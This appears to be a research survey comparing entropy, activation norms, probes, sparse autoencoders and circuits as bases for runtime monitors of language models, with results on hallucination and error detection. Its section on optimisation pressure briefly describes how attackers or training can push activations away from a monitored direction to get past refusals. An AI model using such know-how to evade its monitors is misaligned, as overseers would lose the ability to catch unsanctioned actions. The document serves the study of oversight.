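# Aggregate statistics or circuits as the basis for monitoring AI models at runtime

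## What a runtime monitor can read, and how to judge one

A runtime monitor is a system that scores a language model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while people are using the model, and flags some of them. A flag can block a reply, halt an action or send the case to a human reviewer. Some monitors read only text. Others read the numbers inside the network, which engineers can use to compute an aggregate statistic or look for a circuit. An aggregate statistic is one or a few numbers that summarise a whole probability distribution or vector of internal activity. A circuit is a part of the network that experiments have shown to carry out a particular computation. A statistic takes almost no effort to compute but doesn't identify the cause of what it measures. Finding a circuit is a lot of work, but it may explain why the model produced an output. Most internal monitors now in use are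 probes, small classifiers trained on the network's activity, which fall somewhere between statistics and circuits.

### What monitoring is for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, treats monitoring as one part of oversight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into three stages: developers audit a model before release, monitor it during use, and investigate incidents afterwards. It also lists four surfaces that overseers can read: the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), its external actions, and its messages to other AI systems. Monitors based on entropy, probes or circuits all read the activations or the output probabilities computed directly from them.

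According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring is meant to detect when a system makes a mistake, attempts an unauthorised action or pursues an unsanctioned strategy, and then to trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that a core approach is to block an agent's action before it causes harm. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. They say it is now common for a second language model to do the monitoring by reading the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

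That timing limits which methods a monitor can use. An analysis that takes an hour per output can be too slow to prevent an incident but still excellent for investigating it afterward.

### One token through a transformer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector at the last token, "in", has to turn into a prediction of "Paris". It does so by passing through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the step as

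hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Each layer has two working parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads, and each head copies information from some earlier tokens into the current position. In the example, heads have to bring information about "Eiffel" and "Tower" to "in". The MLP then works on each position separately. Patching experiments that van Duijn and colleagues describe often traced factual associations to MLPs in the middle layers, so for this prompt, attention plausibly gathers the landmark's name and an MLP contributes the city. Every part adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution.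 Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed to an answer.

After the last layer, L, the model converts the vector into probabilities:

p = softmax(LN(h_L) W)

Here LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector, and W is the output matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

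A monitor can read from this process at any point. Output entropy is computed from p, at the end. Activation norms, the logit lens and probes use the residual stream at intermediate layers. Attribution graphs and circuits cover many layers and the connections between them.

### The aggregate statistics

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

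H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units of bits. Suppose that only four tokens are possible. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, and the three unlikely tokens account for 0.20 of that. If all four have probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. Low entropy therefore means a confident prediction and high entropy an unconfident one. (Some papers use natural logarithms and report nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

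The entropy formula uses the probabilities but ignores which tokens they belong to, so the first distribution scores 0.24 bits whether the favoured token is "Paris" or "Rome". Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a confident error, meaning a wrong output to which the model gave high probability, from a confident correct answer. Entropy can also be high when the content is not in doubt, as when a model splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large" and scores one bit.

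The activation norm is the length of an activation vector x with n entries:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The norm of the residual stream measures how strong the activity is at some point in the network, but not its direction, which carries most of the meaning. Layers keep adding to the stream, so the norm tends to change with depth, and a sensible threshold for one layer is wrong for another. The normalisation step before the output matrix removes the final vector's length, so the norm can carry information that is missing from the output probabilities and their entropy.

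With the logit lens, researchers take the vector from an intermediate layer and treat it as if it were the last:

pₗ = softmax(LN(hₗ) W)

The result is a provisional next-token distribution for every layer. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" might rank hundredth at one layer and first at the next, which would suggest that the fact entered between the two. A monitor can also discard the token identities and keep only the entropy of pₗ at each layer, which reduces the readable distribution to an aggregate statistic.

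Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the logit lens often gives gibberish or high-entropy distributions in early layers, because the residual stream isn't yet in a form that suits the output matrix. High entropy at layer 2 may therefore come from this mismatch and have no bearing on whether the model has the answer. The tuned lens addresses this by training a separate translation for each layer, so that the layer's distribution matches the model's final output as closely as possible. With that correction, facts are often legible earlier than the logit lens suggests.

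### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts a property that people have labelled. In its commonest form it is linear:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled examples sets the vector w and the number b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the label is "harmful request", w is a direction in activation space that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

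Which tokens a probe reads depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. For other tasks, a standard probe averages the residual stream over all the tokens of the reply. What a probe predicts also depends on the labels used to train it. In the multiple-choice experiments, one set of probes learned to predict the option the model would pick, and another learned to predict the correct option, from activations at the same position. A developer who wants to catch errors needs to know which of the two a probe predicts.

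Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name two weaknesses of probes. First, probes need carefully chosen data, so they find only concepts that somebody already thought to define. Second, they detect correlation, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Accidental correlations are easy to find because activation vectors are so long. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a probe on its own should only suggest hypotheses about mechanism, which other experiments must then confirm. This limitation matters less for a monitor, because a correlation that holds up on new cases is enough to raise an alarm, even if it explains nothing.

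### Features, circuits and the evidence for them

Individual neurons make poor units of explanation, since one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things. A network seems to store more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and tolerating some overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list c, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

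c = ReLU(E(x − b) + a),  x̂ = Dc + b

E and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity in c. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Each entry of c is a feature, and people or language models can describe many features by looking at the texts that activate them most. A monitor that reads only features misses whatever the reconstruction loses.

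A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. It therefore approximates what the MLP computes in a readable form, whereas an SAE describes what a vector contains. Researchers can replace the MLPs with transcoders and draw an attribution graph for a single input. The graph's nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly each feature influenced others and the final output.

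Identifying a circuit is a stronger claim about a model than reporting an aggregate statistic. Van Duijn and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation that is necessary and sufficient for some function. Their standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later reaches A again, a head in an early layer has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. A later head uses that record to locate B and copies it as the prediction. A larger circuit, found in the small model GPT-2, uses 26 attention heads to identify which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object.

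Drawing such a diagram proves nothing, and researchers rely on interventions to test it. In ablation they switch components off and observe what changes. If everything outside the proposed circuit can go and the behaviour remains, the circuit is faithful. Sharkey and colleagues list two further checks: completeness, whether the circuit leaves out any component that matters, and minimality, whether it contains any that doesn't. Patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower and on a corrupted one about the Colosseum, copy a single activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much of the original answer returns:

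effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If "Paris" has probability 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is 0.75, so the patched component carries most of the relevant information.

The record of this evidence is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues report that simple early circuits turned out to be unfaithful, and that measures of faithfulness depend on how researchers carry out the intervention. Backup components, which compensate when others fail, are a further complication. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that a circuit may match a model's average performance on a task well and still be a poor approximation for any individual input. This matters especially for monitoring because a runtime monitor always has to assess an individual input. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because researchers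 draw a new one for each input, but a person or program then has to interpret each graph.

The table puts the possible bases in order, from the least to the most mechanistic.

| Basis | What it reads | What it needs in advance | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Final probabilities | A threshold | The prediction was unconfident |
| Activation norm | One activation vector | A layer and a threshold | Activity was unusually strong or weak |
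| Logit-lens entropy | Intermediate layers, through the output matrix | Layers and a threshold | Provisional predictions were unusually spread out or concentrated |
| Probe | Residual stream, at one token or averaged | Labelled examples | The activations resemble the labelled bad cases |
| SAE features | Activations at one or more layers | A trained SAE and descriptions of its features | Particular describable features were active |
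| Attribution graph | Features across many layers | Transcoders and a way to score graphs | Influence flowed along a suspicious route |
| Circuit | Specific heads, MLPs or features | Causal experiments on the behaviour | A known computation was running |

Probes fall between aggregate statistics and circuits. A linear probe gives one number, as a statistic does, but the number corresponds to a named property and a specific direction inside the network. Jordan Taylor writes in a summary of UK AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, that linear probes are starting to enter production, while more advanced white-box techniques (those that read a model's internals) remain experimental. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the laboratories that deploy linear probes.

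### Four tests for a monitor

Researchers usually measure a monitor's reliability by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice. For example, a monitor might score 2% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the rest below every harmful case. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but if the operator can flag at most 1% of harmless cases, the monitor would catch no harmful ones.

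The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, is therefore the more practical figure, and how low it needs to be depends on how rare harmful cases are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms are then correct. But a developer needs tens of thousands of harmless test cases to show that a monitor reaches 0.01%, and many published evaluations would be far too small for that.

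A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether an alarm refers to a single step or a whole run. If a monitor scores every step of an agent's work and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, it will flag 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs, assuming its errors are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes the choice of unit among the things a developer must justify before calling a score an alarm. It also cites earlier work warning that a detector can score 0.998 without identifying malicious content, and that acting on the output of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can reduce an agent's success.

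The number of false alarms we can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. Let π be precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a correct alarm improves the chance of a good outcome by g and a false one reduces it by c, the monitor helps on balance when π exceeds c/(g + c). With g at 0.40 and c at 0.15, only about 27% of alarms need to be correct. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) measured the harm from false alarms by inserting warning tags into sound but unfinished derivations. When the prompt told the models to rethink, Qwen still reached the correct answer in 84.0% of cases, but Mistral did so in only 58.3% and Llama in 53.4%. The break-even precision therefore varied considerably between models, though in favourable conditions a monitor could raise accuracy even when more than 70% of its alarms were false. These figures apply to rechecking a mathematics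 problem, and c is very different for an alarm that suspends a customer's account.

A monitor that runs on all traffic repeats its computation for every token the model reads or writes. A linear probe on a vector of 8,000 numbers needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion. Entropy and norms also take little compute. An SAE with 65,000 features needs about a billion operations at one layer, still under 1% of the model's own work, but the total grows quickly for a method that needs a sparse replacement at every layer. A second language model that reads the transcript needs far more compute than a probe. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, found that they outperformed every text monitor restricted to the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost, but warned that false positives may be a problem in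 realistic deployments.

Developers must find a circuit before they can monitor it, but they only need to do this once for each model and behaviour. A full patching sweep requires one run of the model for every component, and the faster gradient-based substitute is only approximate. A circuit that took months to establish could in principle take little compute to monitor, if a few of its components are enough to detect the behaviour.

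Every monitor misses cases, so one way to judge a monitor is by whether its operators can explain why. If entropy was low on a wrong answer, they can do little except move the threshold. If a probe fails, they can examine its training data and may find, for instance, that it learned to react to the word "bomb" in any context. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. A monitor built on features or a circuit should allow a more specific diagnosis, such as a feature with a misleading description or an unmapped second route to the same behaviour.

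**Behaviour under optimization pressure.** Optimization pressure is any process that may change a monitored signal without changing what the signal was meant to reveal. Attackers apply it when they search for inputs that pass the monitor. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers who knew which direction in activation space drives a chat model's refusals, and who searched for prompts that kept the activations away from that direction to get past the refusals. Training can apply the same pressure without an attacker, most directly when developers reward a model for a low monitor score. Taylor's summary advises developers to keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training entirely, so that an independent check remains.

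Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the problem, because new training can shift the activations that a monitor relies on. A probe also doesn't transfer directly to a different model, because each model has its own internal coordinates. *Relative Representations* tries to solve this by describing each activation relative to a fixed set of anchor prompts.

### The opening case for each side

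Monitors based on aggregate statistics can run without a full account of how a large model works, which nobody yet has. Entropy and norms need few labels or none, and they can be used on a new model the day it arrives. Unusual values may accompany a failure that nobody anticipated, whereas a probe finds only what its labels describe. Statistics are also easy to test at scale, which helps in reaching the low false positive rates needed in deployment. Sharkey and colleagues, who focus on mechanisms, accept part of this argument. They write that it may be hard to tell a feature that merely recognises deception from a mechanism that produces it, but that a correlational method that flags both can still help to catch the second.

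The argument for monitoring circuits is that an alarm should come with a reason. A reviewer who knows only that the model's entropy was high can't tell whether the cause was a hard question, an ambiguous one or an attack. Knowing that a particular computation ran, or that an expected one did not, lets the reviewer judge whether the alarm makes sense and shows an engineer where to attempt a repair. A second argument is that circuits are a more robust signal. If misbehaviour depends on a circuit, an attacker can't suppress the circuit without also losing the misbehaviour, whereas entropy can change for many reasons unrelated to harm.

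That last claim depends on the circuit being necessary, and networks often have redundant routes to the same result. Sharkey and colleagues also argue that interpretability methods should compete with the alternatives on real tasks that weren't chosen to favor those methods. For a monitor, the alternative is often a probe that needs a few thousand multiplications per token. Even an accurate circuit is useful for monitoring only if it catches cases that the probe misses, or makes the probe's errors easier to correct, by enough to justify the work of finding it.

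## Output entropy and activation norms as warnings of error

A low probability on the token the model chose is the warning of error that takes the least computation. Researchers had long used this signal with image classifiers, where a low top probability often accompanies a wrong label, and they applied it to language models with little change. Because an answer contains many tokens, they usually summarized it by the average log probability of the chosen tokens, often reported as perplexity, or by the average entropy over all positions.

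Token entropy is harder to interpret in free text than in a classifier's output, because it also rises when a model is only choosing between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring disagreement in meaning. Their software samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

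SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c, or simply the share of samples in it if the probabilities are unavailable. One of their examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answered correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). If six of ten samples gave the first answer and four the second, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits. If all ten gave the same answer in different words, it would be zero.

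The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In their 2024 tests across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which needs no labels, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy over token sequences reached 0.691, and a simple probe trained on the model's final hidden state reached 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

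Semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because it requires generating ten more answers and comparing them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduced a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, but it still requires several full answers. The semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues presented in 2024 avoid repeated sampling by estimating semantic entropy from hidden states. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to reduce the compute needed while keeping the signal's quality. The probes still predict disagreement between samples, though, so they should miss any error on which the samples would have agreed.

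Later evaluations also lowered the estimate of how well these signals work. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that many studies had identified wrong answers using ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Human annotators often disagreed with those labels and agreed much more often with a language model acting as judge, so the researchers rescored the detectors with the judge's labels. This could lower scores substantially. On one question set, for example, the AUROC of perplexity for a Mistral model fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The table gives averages over three question sets under the judge's labels.

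| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore (agreement between the activations of several answers) | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| LogDet (spread of the activations in one answer) | 0.520 | 0.544 |

Semantic entropy held up best. But *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple measures of answer length could match or beat it, so these detectors may work partly because wrong answers are longer. *BEACON* (2026) reports that, on a newer benchmark, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, while a detector that combines it with 30 other features reached 0.825. The combined detector's developers made this comparison, so it may favor their method, but semantic entropy's score near 0.6 suggests that its performance depends heavily on the questions.

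An alarm from semantic entropy is also hard to interpret. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that a high value indicates uncertainty but does not show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and fails to route it.

### Confident errors

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that are confidently wrong. This limitation matters more if such errors are common.

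In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since the samples agree on every self-consistent error. Other signals also weakened, which the definition does not guarantee. Token probability scored between 0.46 and 0.63. Probes trained and tested on the same question set did much better, at 0.75 to 0.86, but they had scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the inconsistent errors.

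Tan and colleagues also counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, checking for disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of errors.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models made confident errors on questions they could answer, which suggests that such errors do not always reflect false beliefs picked up in training. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put the same questions into a mildly distracting prompt, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and the model got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated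 right answers from wrong ones. This held whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy.

High-probability errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on a trivia dataset, the sets of these errors under two different prompts overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for randomly chosen errors. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made high-probability errors more common. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while after tuning about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen on the base model would therefore miss many more errors in the version that people use.

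In long answers, entropy can signal an error too briefly to be a reliable warning. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared Qwen3 models token by token with a stronger model from the same family. At the first unsupported claim in an answer, both the smaller model's entropy and its disagreement with the stronger model rose. The entropy then fell by half within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. Once the false claim is in the text, the model can continue from it fluently, with low entropy.

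The first false claim also made a second more likely, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. These follow-on claims outnumbered first claims by nearly four to one, but their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Chakrabarti compared wrong claims with other wrong claims, so the result doesn't show how many would fall below a given threshold. Still, it suggests that an entropy monitor should react to the first spike, because averaging over a long answer will dilute it.

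### Entropy Sentinel: accuracy over a body of traffic

Averages are more useful for estimating how often a model is wrong than for identifying which answers are wrong. A developer may want to know, for example, the model's error rate on chemistry questions this week. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates such rates from the final output probabilities alone, unlike methods that compute entropy at intermediate layers.

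For each token of an answer, the monitor computes the entropy over the 20 most likely candidates, which many commercial interfaces provide. This produces an entropy trace with one value per token. Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary made little difference, changing the AUROC of a typical statistic by about 0.002 for Phi-3.5-Mini.

Traces differ in length, so the monitor compresses each into 17 numbers. Ten describe the distribution of entropies in the answer: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, five quantiles, skewness and kurtosis. Another is their sum. The remaining six come from the probabilities of the tokens the model chose, and some of these repeat the same information (perplexity, for example, ranks answers exactly as the average log probability does).

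A small classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled answers to turn the 17 numbers into an estimated probability P(x) that answer x is correct. Averaging these estimates over all the answers in a domain D gives its estimated accuracy:

A(D) = (1/|D|) Σ P(x)

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested this on nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. They trained the classifier on one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others. In one setup, they trained on an easy benchmark, GSM8K, and a hard one, OlympiadBench. On average, the estimates for the eight unseen benchmarks were off by three percentage points for Phi-3.5-Mini and 15 for GPT-OSS.

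The second experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, covered about 1,300 turns of real user conversations in 11 categories. A language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on ten categories, predicted the average score in the eleventh, and repeated this for every category. The table compares the two experiments.

| Model | Average error on unseen science benchmarks | Correlation with true accuracy | Correlation with judge's scores on conversations |
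|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.07 | 0.98 | −0.22 |

The monitor worked on conversations for four models. For the other five, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Good results on science questions did not predict whether the monitor would work on conversations. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 3B look identical in the first two columns, yet Ministral's estimates for conversations had a slight tendency to rank the categories in reverse order. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain the difference, so a developer would have to check each model against a judge before relying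 on the monitor. Even the correlation of 0.91 was calculated from 11 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.98.

It is also unclear what the monitor detects when it works. The categories are kinds of task, so entropy could partly reflect the type of task: creative writing is less predictable than arithmetic, and a judge may score the two differently. Length doesn't fully explain the results, because length alone correlated with the judge's scores at 0.13 for Phi and 0.75 for Llama, and adding it to the entropy features changed little.

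The choice of training data mattered more than the choice of classifier. With one training benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and with four it was 6 to 16. The worst training sets contained only hard questions, which gave the classifier few examples of success. A simpler method, which counts how many answers fall on the right side of a threshold on one statistic, did at least as well on the science benchmarks. With maximum entropy as the statistic, its median error across all training sets was 8 points, against 13 for the random forest. The simpler method can't learn from a judge's graded scores, so the conversation experiment needed the random forest.

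### Why a good average can hide a bad answer

Estimating accuracy across many answers is much easier than detecting a single wrong one. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a monitor assigns every answer a 0.7 chance of being correct. The monitor's estimate of overall accuracy is perfect, but it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

For Entropy Sentinel, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared the error in each accuracy estimate with the monitor's AUROC on individual answers and found almost no relation (R² was 0.005 for one training set and 0.097 for another). Some accuracy estimates were good even when the monitor was near chance on individual answers. Errors in the individual scores cancel out in the average if they are not biased in one direction.

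On single answers, the entropy statistics performed inconsistently. The sum of entropies over an answer was often the best, but on the MATH benchmark its AUROC was 0.93 for Qwen3 4B and only 0.60 for Qwen3 8B. For GPT-OSS on the same benchmark, the summed log probabilities scored 0.91, while their average scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Unlike an average, a sum grows with every token, so much of that 0.91 probably came from wrong answers being longer.

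A developer can use a monitor of averages to choose which kind of traffic to examine, but not to decide whether to block a particular reply. Such a monitor is also unsuited to detecting rare harms. If 100 requests in a million go badly wrong, they change the average by a hundredth of a percentage point, and Entropy Sentinel's typical error was hundreds of times larger. Changes to the temperature or the prompt format can shift the entropies without any change in quality, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recommend retraining the classifier whenever those settings change. Reinforcement learning can also shift a model's entropy.

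### What activations add to confidence

If the output probabilities miss confident errors, the model's activations are the obvious next place to look. Many studies have found that probes on activations can predict errors, but a probe might succeed only by detecting the confidence already visible in the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of the probes' predictive power remains after controlling for that confidence.

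Carmichael measures error as the loss on each token of ordinary text, mostly from Wikipedia. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" 0.01, the loss is 0.11 nats when the text continues with "Paris" and 4.6 when it continues with "Rome". The model's confidence, meaning its highest probability, is 0.9 in both cases. A useful probe would give the second case a higher score from the activations alone, before the next token appears.

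The test relies on partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third has been accounted for. Carmichael ranks all the tokens by probe score, by loss, by confidence and by activation norm. A linear fit then predicts the probe-score ranks from the ranks for confidence and norm, and another does the same for the loss ranks. What each fit fails to predict is its residual, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. With only one control, z, there is a simple formula:

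r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For example, if a probe's output correlates with loss at 0.5, and both correlate with confidence at −0.6, the partial correlation controlling for confidence is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the original correlation.

On the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, an error-detecting probe's correlation with loss was 0.514. Controlling for output confidence and activation norm reduced it to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the same controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models. For anyone who already has the output probabilities, such a probe may therefore add much less information than its raw correlation suggests.

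Confidence in this test means only the highest probability. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output, the partial correlation fell again for GPT-2, to 0.211, and fell from 0.240 to 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A monitor that already computes entropy therefore has less to gain from the probe. Some of the probe's remaining signal does seem to be missing from the output side. Carmichael trained a small network to predict loss from GPT-2's last layer and added its predictions to the standard controls, and a partial correlation of 0.140 remained.

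### Activation norms

The activation norm would be an even cheaper internal signal than a probe, since it needs no training. Carmichael tested it on GPT-2 along with three other hand-made statistics. Their partial correlations with loss, after controlling for confidence and norm, were:

| Signal | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Activation norm | −0.002 |
| Sum of squared activations | −0.010 |
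| Share of active entries | −0.057 |
| Entropy of the activation vector | −0.110 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.282 |

The test could not have shown a relationship between the norm and loss, because the norm was one of the two controls, and controlling for a variable removes all of its own variation. The same problem applies to the sum of squared activations, which is the norm squared and so ranks tokens in the same order. The test was more informative for the other two statistics. The entropy of the activation vector had a weak negative relationship with loss, and the share of active entries had almost none.

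In a more informative check on the norm, Carmichael controlled for it alone. The probe's correlation on GPT-2 was still 0.514, so the probe was not simply measuring the norm. The norm may miss what the probe finds because the directions with the most activity dominate it, and the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the direction in which GPT-2's activations vary most. The ten main directions of variation together accounted for only 3.7% of the probe's direction. A sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features also lost some of this faint signal, since a probe on its features scored 0.255, compared with 0.288 on the raw activations.

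In *The Illusion of Progress*, LogDet performed barely above chance on both models, which is also evidence against untrained summaries of activations. There is no good evidence that the activation norm can warn of wrong answers, though it might still help detect strange inputs, which neither study tested.

### Training can erase the signal

A trained probe can also fail if the model doesn't keep the information in a readable form. Carmichael examined this with Pythia, a suite of models that differ in size but share training data and most of their training recipe. Six of the eight sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The other two, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, scored about 0.10, as did a second version of the larger one trained on deduplicated data. Neither trying every layer nor using a nonlinear probe helped.

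Checkpoints saved during training show that the signal was present earlier. After 256 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.315 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model 0.297. Both fell below 0.14 by step 16,000. The smaller model then recovered and finished at 0.246, while the larger finished at 0.106, even though it was better at predicting text. Ordinary training, with no attempt to teach either model to evade a monitor, removed most of the signal the probe could read.

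Carmichael attributes the loss to architecture, because the affected Pythia models are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's score fluctuated during training and was back up to 0.214 at step 64,000, so its final score may depend partly on when training stopped. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also match each other in number of layers, number of heads and vector width, but score 0.313 and 0.093. Whatever the cause, a probe that worked on one model may find no signal in the next, so developers should measure the signal again for each new model.

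### How many more errors a probe catches

It is hard to tell from a partial correlation of 0.28 how many errors a probe would catch, so Carmichael also tested this directly. The test used three question-answering datasets and three instruction-tuned models, with probes trained only on Wikipedia text. One monitor flagged the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence, and the other flagged the 20% with the highest probe scores. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and model, the errors that only the probe monitor caught made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. Carmichael summarises this as the probe catching about one in eight of the confident errors that the confidence monitor misses, but the percentages are shares of all errors, including those the confidence monitor caught.

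The result is also weaker than it sounds, because random flagging would do nearly as well. If confidence catches 35% of errors, flagging a random 20% of answers will catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13%. Carmichael calculated this baseline for GPT-2 on ordinary text and got the same figure, 13.0%, while the probe caught 14.9%. At a 10% flag rate, the probe caught 10.8% and random flagging 8.1%. On GPT-2, the probe therefore caught only two or three percentage points more errors than random flagging.

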